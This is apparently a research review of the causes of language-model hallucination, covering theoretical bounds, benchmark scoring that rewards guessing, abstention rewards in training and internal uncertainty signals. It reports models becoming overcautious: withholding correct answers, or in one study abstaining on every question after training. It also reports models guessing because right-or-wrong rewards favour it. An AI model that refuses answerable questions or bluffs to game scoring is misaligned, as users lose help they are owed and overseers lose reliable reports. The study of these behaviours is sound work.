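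The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on the errors people encounter. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but that set need not match the facts of this world. The proof relies on worlds like one where the correct answer to 3 + 8 is defined as 12, which would make a calculator that gives 11 wrong.

The definition of hallucination is also very broad. A literal reading counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. Yet Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to a model with outside knowledge sources, such as a search engine. Their case is stronger for problems that need more computation than a model can do, such as listing every string of *n* letters when *n* is large,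 though even then a model could say that the list is too long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model may be wrong on infinitely many questions, but point out that users may rarely ask them. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in every million questions they ask.

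Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers and returns a blank for anything else. The program needs an enormous amount of data, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They use the program only to show that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not diagonalisation.

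### What the statistical bound allows

The bound from Kalai and colleagues does not make hallucination inevitable either. It applies to every language model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, as it should be for a well-trained base model. Suppose that 80% of the training examples about birthdays give a date and 20% say "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. All of its output is above the threshold, compared with 20% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.8. Twice its classification error is also 0.8, so the two cancel out and the bound does not require any errors.

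The same example shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. A base model can learn to abstain on 20% of birthday questions without learning which ones to abstain on, so it will still give dates for some people whose birthdays never appeared in that text.

Kalai and Vempala, who proved the bound, wrote that despite their paper's title, the result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that it is inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". This assistant would be very limited, but it would never hallucinate. In a December 2025 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

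Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed on AA-Omniscience, even without search, which supports the narrower claim. Google has not published Argon's singleton rate or tested its base model in this way, so it is unknown how much post-training helped. But a model that has learned a great deal from text can evidently decline most of the questions it would get wrong.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

Few outsiders can test the prediction on leading models, because they would need the training data to count how often each fact appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead trained small models on data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which predict each word or name from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often statements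 were repeated, then had each model generate 10,000 statements.

As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction, but the singleton rate alone would imply an error rate close to 100% at the top of the range. The gap is consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because the models also became less calibrated as that rate rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between types of model and data, so a singleton rate of 20% does not necessarily mean that 20% of statements will be false.

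They also fine-tuned four larger but still old models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. These models also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. Miao and Kearns then made the models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples, which made a lower error rate possible but did not ensure one. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate, measured as a share of generated statements, by about 40%, without making it worse at recalling facts when prompted. With GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

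A drawback of repetition is that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts too often. These experiments used simple facts with a fixed format, so they provide little evidence on whether the method would work on a model trained on much of the internet. The published paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so further tests by researchers with no connection to the theory would be useful.

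### How small the unavoidable part can be

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They use "innovation" to mean producing any statement that is not in the training data. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and few of them are, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. If one in 365 unseen birthday claims is true, on average at least 364 of every 365 such claims the model generates will be false. Neither spreading guesses over many dates nor concentrating on one helps, because nothing in the training data indicates which date is right.

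More training data does not change that proportion, though it can leave fewer facts unseen. A model can still avoid hallucinating by repeating only what it has read, including "I don't know" if that was in the data. The result also holds only if there is no way to tell true unseen statements from false ones. A model that has learned addition, for example, can correctly compute a sum it has never seen.

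Das and Srivastava tested the connection on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely matched the share that human and AI judges said could not be reviews. But a garbled review is not much like a factual error such as a wrong birthday, and they say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

Another line of theory studies an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language, here just a set of valid strings, and must produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for any positive error rate, there are collections of languages that an algorithm barred from repeating itself can generate at that rate but no lower. No single minimum therefore applies to every kind of knowledge. For some collections, the algorithm can produce only a negligible share of the valid strings,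 however much it is allowed to hallucinate.

An assistant that is allowed to abstain can avoid all false answers about arbitrary facts, but to do so without refusing questions it could answer, it must recognise which facts it has learned. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucination even while the model continues to produce new statements. Post-training provides such feedback, but it can also teach a model to guess if it rewards a correct guess more than "I don't know".

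## The view that tests and rewards teach models to guess

Post-training could teach models to abstain when they don't know an answer, yet most leading models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a model that says "I don't know" scores no better than one that invents an answer. Developers use these scores to choose among training data, methods and model versions. They can also use a right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which directly strengthens guessing.

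### When guessing pays

If a model hasn't learned someone's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by naming a date and no chance by abstaining. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and would still outscore a model that always abstained. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a question with a finite number of possible answers, provided that one of them earns a point and abstaining never does. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to those answers, at least one must have a better than zero chance of being right.

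Two small OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. On the SimpleQA questions, the older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5 mini abstained on most questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini had led only because it guessed more.

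A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it scores on average:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Rearranging gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each error.

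| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (*t*) | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores *t*, answering gives a higher expected score only when *p* exceeds *t*. Neither scoring method is new, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to decide. They propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Students usually know whether an exam deducts marks for errors and guess accordingly, but a model taking an ordinary test has to infer this.

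The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose a model answers whenever it judges an answer at least 90% likely to be right, but such answers are right only 70% of the time. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it would lose an average of 2 points per answer.

### What the main tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems.

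The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The sample is only ten tests, and the people who chose them were arguing that tests reward guessing. HELM, one of the four leaderboards, belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, and in some of these the correct answer is "I don't know". But the sample includes tests that developers use to promote their models. For example, Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

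Humanity's Last Exam also reports models' calibration error, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

WildBench's instructions may reflect what many users want. Someone trying to remember a film may prefer a title that might be wrong to no title, especially if they can look it up. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. User preference is therefore a good argument for a low penalty for wrong answers on some questions, but not for having no penalties at all.

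Many users would also want something between an answer and a refusal, such as a best guess with a warning. Scoring responses only as correct, wrong or abstained has no separate category for such responses, and Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter article on the 2025 version of their paper, raises the question of what happens when a user needs a more precise measure of confidence than "I don't know".

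### Coding tests

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems that users reported in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the tester runs the project's tests on it. A patch that fails scores zero, and so does a message saying that the model could not find the cause. A programmer would usually prefer the message, because reviewing a wrong patch takes time and accepting it could do damage.

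Revised coding tests have kept this rule. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, overhauls the 731-task SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Automated audits flagged 200 tasks as possibly faulty, 23 software engineers reviewed every flag, and the developers made the grading harder to cheat. These changes should make the scores more accurate, but the main score is still the percentage of tasks resolved, so a model that reports it could not solve a task gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch.

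One exception is the test in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), which measured how often coding agents left the code alone on 200 SWE-bench tasks where the correct fix had already been applied. The paper reports this abstention rate separately from the share of problems solved. An agent that can't solve a genuine problem still gets no credit for admitting it.

### An experiment with open rubrics

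A technique that makes a model more truthful can look like a step backwards if it also costs some correct answers. To see whether open rubrics would change this, Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple remedy for hallucination:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
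2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Asking a model the same question twice can help catch errors, because a model that is guessing a date may well give a different one the second time. Asking again can't catch an error that the model repeats.

The ordinary version of the questions did not mention scoring. In the open-rubric version, each question stated how much credit an abstention would earn, which the researchers set to match a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The table shows the average score per question, first without the remedy and then with it, where the highest possible score is 1.

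| Model | Ordinary, no penalty (accuracy) | Ordinary, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

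The remedy lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring and raised every other score in the table, and all of these differences were statistically significant. GPT-5's ordinary scores imply that the remedy cut its wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per hundred questions and its correct answers from 49 to 42. Few people who rely on the answers would object to that change, but it would lower GPT-5's score by seven points on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

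The small gains in the open-rubric column with no penalty come from a second attempt rather than from abstaining. Abstaining cannot raise a score when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the remedy with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. With that prompt, GPT-5 rose from 0.50 to 0.51. A developer could therefore build a system that abstains when errors are penalized without losing points when they are not. But a leaderboard that used only the version with no penalty would still give developers no reason to build one.

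Telling the models how they would be scored helped even without the remedy. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to guess, so its usual tendency to abstain had lowered its accuracy by nine points. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy didn't change, because it already attempted almost every question.

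The models did much worse when wrong answers carried larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The objection that models misjudge their own chances of being right is therefore serious, because an open rubric only gives a model the confidence threshold for answering and doesn't help it judge whether it meets that threshold. The remedy raised the scores at these penalties too, though it requires three calls to the model instead of one.

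### Prompts without a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that did well on open rubrics might still guess when a user asks a question without giving a confidence threshold. The company that builds a product could state the threshold for the user in the instructions sent with every request.

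In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this kind on questions about little-known facts. They told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, so the probability of being correct, *p*, must exceed 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, but the reward for abstaining had the largest effect.

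| GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Told the payoffs, with the other guidance | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The researchers asked for a best guess after every abstention to find how many correct answers each prompt had suppressed. The plain instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. It made Llama 3 8B, an older open model, answer only 0.2% of the questions. Stating the payoffs controlled abstention more precisely, but not exactly. If GPT-5 mini had answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, no more than about 30% of its answers should have been wrong, but 36% were.

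### Rewarding abstention in training

Prompting doesn't change the model, so a more direct way to test whether rewards teach models to guess is to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their training method samples several responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores −1. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every response has the same score, so training does not favor abstaining.

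Their alternative gives abstentions a score of 0. Training then strengthens abstention when a group's average score is below zero, meaning it has more wrong answers than correct ones, and weakens it when the average is above zero. The model should therefore learn to abstain on questions it would get wrong more than half the time, which is the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 implies.

The table gives the average results on four sets of factual questions, without search, as percentages of all questions.

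| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 32 | 53 | 15 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| Llama, abstention scores 0 | 31 | 21 | 49 |
| Qwen, before this training | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 29 | 71 | 1 |
| Qwen, abstention scores 0 | 19 | 13 | 69 |

The right-or-wrong reward made both models more accurate, but it also almost eliminated abstention and increased the number of wrong answers. This is the clearest evidence that rewards can teach guessing, since the models and training questions were otherwise the same. Compared with that reward, scoring abstentions at 0 led Llama to give 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 6 fewer correct ones. Qwen gave 10 fewer correct answers per hundred, down from 29.

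Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on one set of questions, supplying search results. Raising *r* from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers from 27% to 19% of questions and correct answers by only about one percentage point, to 57%. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers to 16%, but correct ones fell to about 51%.

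Training does not always bring a model near the intended threshold. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two even smaller models on questions from medical entrance exams. With *r* at 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between the settings mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a model abstaining on all of them.

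*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always score higher in these groups, so the model may learn to abstain in general before it learns which questions it can answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. Jha and colleagues encountered the opposite problem when they trained Granite on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite abstained from only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and by the end it abstained from none.

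Other researchers vary the reward to avoid these extremes. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, initially sets the credit for abstaining at one minus the agent's estimated chance of answering the question correctly. An agent with an 80% chance would earn 0.2 for abstaining, and one with a 20% chance would earn 0.8. The researchers then reduce the credit if the agent starts to abstain too much.

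Training can also include a stated threshold. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user specifies a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and the model earns 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. Substituting this reward for *r* in the formula above gives a threshold of *t*, so the method trains models to follow the kind of instruction an open rubric contains.

Wei and Jha experimented on models far smaller than current leading models, whose developers rarely publish their rewards in this much detail. The experiments show that a right-or-wrong reward can produce guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing in a model like GPT-6.2 Astra comes from such a reward.

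### Whether scoring has changed

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that adding a few new hallucination tests would have little effect while hundreds of others rewarded guessing. They wanted the main tests to change. Some leaderboards and developers have since begun to report how often models abstain or to penalise errors, but accuracy is still the main measure.

Artificial Analysis has gone further than most in rewarding caution. VentureBeat reported that version 4 of its Intelligence Index gave accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience a weight of 6.25% each. Accuracy now counts for 10% and hallucination rate for 5%, so the index rewards caution less than before, both in absolute terms and relative to accuracy. Coding tests make up 25% of the index, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka's guide to version 5.0.

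The index's formula can also reward a model for withholding an answer it knows. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 of every hundred questions correctly. If it had said "I don't know" to one of those 79, it would have lost 0.10 index points for accuracy but gained 0.13 because its hallucination rate would have fallen from 12/21 to 12/22. Its index score would have risen slightly even though its net score would have fallen by one.

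Developers' reports are mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's early 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for the net score. They also cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, which the test's creators had not intended. The Algorithmic Bridge doubted that competing companies would adopt scoring that draws attention to their models' flaws. This is a reasonable worry about companies' own announcements, but independent testers can penalise errors without the companies' agreement.

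Choosing a penalty is also difficult. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but sixth when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although it had answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly and abstained from 75%. Every model scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher than any of them.

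Ravikumar therefore proposes publishing the ranking at a range of penalties, next to each model's abstention rate. Readers could then choose the penalty that fits their work and see which models are worth consulting at all. He also recommends comparing abstention rates across languages and user groups. A model that declines to answer medical questions in Swahili may be right to do so, but an average over all languages would hide how little help it gives Swahili speakers.

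Developers may not need new tests to make their models more cautious. Ravikumar considers this the strongest objection to his position, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used post-training to make their models better at abstaining. He replies that training for reasoning can undo some of this progress, citing a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which such training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. However, that study compared only two pairs of models, and some newer reasoning models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess.

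Gemini's hallucination rate fell while most prominent tests, including those for coding, still gave no credit for abstaining. Google's progress therefore counts against the strongest form of the argument, that models will keep guessing until the main tests change. But AA-Omniscience, one of the few prominent tests that reward caution, was already part of the Intelligence Index when Gemini 3 Pro was Google's leading model, before the rate began to fall. Google may have responded to that test, or it may have chosen caution for its own reasons.

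Ravikumar says he would stop treating new scoring as a prerequisite if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a test of when to abstain that reports results separately for possible and impossible tasks. Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience doesn't meet that condition, because every question on that test has an answer.

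## The view that models fail to act on their own uncertainty

Rewarding abstention works only if a model has some way to tell which questions it would get wrong. According to a third explanation of hallucination, a model's internal calculations often contain a signal that it lacks an answer, but the signal has too little effect on what the model writes. If so, developers could reduce hallucination without teaching models any new facts.

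### Calibration before and after post-training

The idea goes back to tests of base models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The probabilities that the largest models gave to each option were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

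OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's base model was also highly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. They attribute the difference to preference training, which, unlike the other two kinds of training, does not penalise a model for probabilities that are too high or too low.

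A poorly calibrated model can still distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it appeared very badly calibrated. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. The adjustment makes every prediction less extreme but leaves the options in the same order, so the raw scores must already have separated likely answers from unlikely ones. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

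### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses, which they tested by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

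Michael Batkin's name was unfamiliar to Haiku. When researchers asked which sport he plays, the model replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. This response came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. For a question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

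The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, which helped to suppress the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers.

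Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy error looks slightly different, since Haiku evidently associated him with the right field but lacked the particular fact. Recognising a name is a rough guide to whether a model can answer a question about that person, and in this case it was misleading. Haiku's error was therefore more a failure to register enough uncertainty than a failure to act on it.

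The evidence comes from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so other mechanisms are probably involved.

### The commit-abstain study

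In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each containing both answerable and unanswerable ones. In one set, the unanswerable questions have no definite answer. In the other two, they come with a passage or several documents that lack the necessary information.

Before a model writes anything, it gives a score to every token that could come first. The researchers listed tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin:

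margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

To test how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, Nguyen and colleagues calculated its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 6, 4 and 1, and three unanswerable ones have margins of 3, −1 and −2. The answerable question has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The model still answers the unanswerable question with a margin of 3. If every margin were 5 points higher,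 the model would answer all six questions, but the AUROC would still be 0.89.

The mean AUROC was 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across combinations of model and question set. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

### Finding the components responsible

A model's layers process a prompt in order, and each contains components that add something to a running total. The final margin is approximately the sum of these contributions, some pushing towards an answer and others towards abstention. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers attached a dial to each component, which could turn its output down as far as zero:

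1. They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
2. From those settings, they ran the adjustment again with added pressure to turn every dial down. Components that stayed on were labelled commitment-promoting.
3. They ran it a third time from the same settings, with pressure to turn every dial up. Components that stayed off were labelled abstention-promoting.

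Most components simply followed the pressure. The median share that resisted was 5.2%, and the researchers call these the commit-abstain circuit.

Components that push the model towards answering tend to come earlier than those that push it towards abstaining. Even when a model ends up abstaining, the running total of their contributions moves towards answering for about the first 80% of the layers and then drops sharply. When it wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% and then falls too little. The later contributions fail because they are too small, and few layers remain to add to them. Being late doesn't in itself weaken them, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. For example, if earlier layers add 6 and later ones subtract 4, the margin is 2 and the model answers.

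When the components that promote abstention were made up to three times stronger, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32% to 42%. With these components at a thousand times their normal strength, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more often, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more often, and made them much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The commitment-promoting components evidently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model towards giving one.

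### What the corrective policy gained

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether the model should answer. They trained it on half of the questions, labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and tested it on the rest. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures, which imply that about half of the test questions were answerable.

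| Average of ten models | Model's own margin | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, as a share of all questions | 69% | 81% |
| Declined, as a share of answerable questions | 32% | 13% |
| Answered, as a share of unanswerable questions | 30% | about 25% |

The gain of 12.2 percentage points shows that the components contain information the models don't fully use. A similar network that read randomly chosen components from outside the circuit made correct decisions only 69% of the time, no better than the margin. But most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. The policy reduced unsupported answers by only about a sixth, so the result is weaker evidence about hallucination than the overall gain suggests.

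A signal that separates answerable from unanswerable questions well on average can also be a poor basis for deciding whether to answer a particular one. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of questions are likely to be unanswerable. If 50 of 1,000 were, a policy with these error rates would correctly decline about 38 of them and wrongly decline about 121 of the other 950, so about three in four of its abstentions would be mistakes. A developer could make it decline less readily, but it would then miss more of the 50 unanswerable questions.

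### Signals about the question and signals about the answer

Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which are what AA-Omniscience measures. Recognising that a passage lacks some information is a different task from recognising that a remembered date is wrong.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested models on 784 questions, some obscure and others about events after the models' training data ended. He trained simple classifiers on each model's internal state just before it replied, and compared them with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its wording and topic. The comparison matters because a question that mentions a recent year is easy to identify as risky without looking inside the model.

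For Qwen3-1.7B, the internal state improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. It improved predictions of whether the model would be correct by only 2.4 points, which was within the noise. Most of the apparent self-knowledge about correctness was therefore available from the question itself. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception, as its internal state improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions. Most of this advantage remained when the classifier moved from one set to another.

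Kazei points out that Llama 3's post-training included refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on the other models describe nothing similar. He can't show from only three model families that this training caused the difference, but it is a plausible explanation. Post-training may partly create the signal.

Other errors may produce no useful signal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that when a model relies on a strong but misleading association, its internal processing resembles the recall of a fact. A model that named Sydney as Australia's capital because "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together might show no sign of doubt. By this account, internal states mainly reveal whether a model is drawing on something it learned, not whether the answer is true.

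Even a good internal signal may add little to what a tester can learn from a model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that using internal states improved error detection substantially on multiple-choice questions but only slightly on another task, where the models' outputs already predicted errors well.

### Larger models

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. The policy improved decisions by an average of 6.3 points, about half the main gain, on question sets it had not been trained on.

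*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test, because all of its questions had answers. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice items and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Each model first had to choose one of four answers to each question. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

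GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted well whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.90. It also predicted whether the model would abstain in the second round, far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. These results count against the strongest form of the view, that models have a signal of their own uncertainty and ignore it.

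But GPT-4o used the signal inefficiently, as a comparison with random abstention shows.

| GPT-4o, per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Option to abstain | 30 | 13 | 57 |
| If it had abstained at random equally often | 28 | 16 | 57 |

GPT-4o withheld about 34 correct answers to avoid 23 wrong ones, and 69% of the answers it gave were right. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those it was most confident about in the first round, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that at least about 80% of its answers would have been right. The warning in the prompt probably made it too cautious, but that doesn't explain why it withheld so many answers that were better founded than the wrong ones it gave. One reason may be that abstention also tracked models' stated confidence, which was a poorer guide to correctness.

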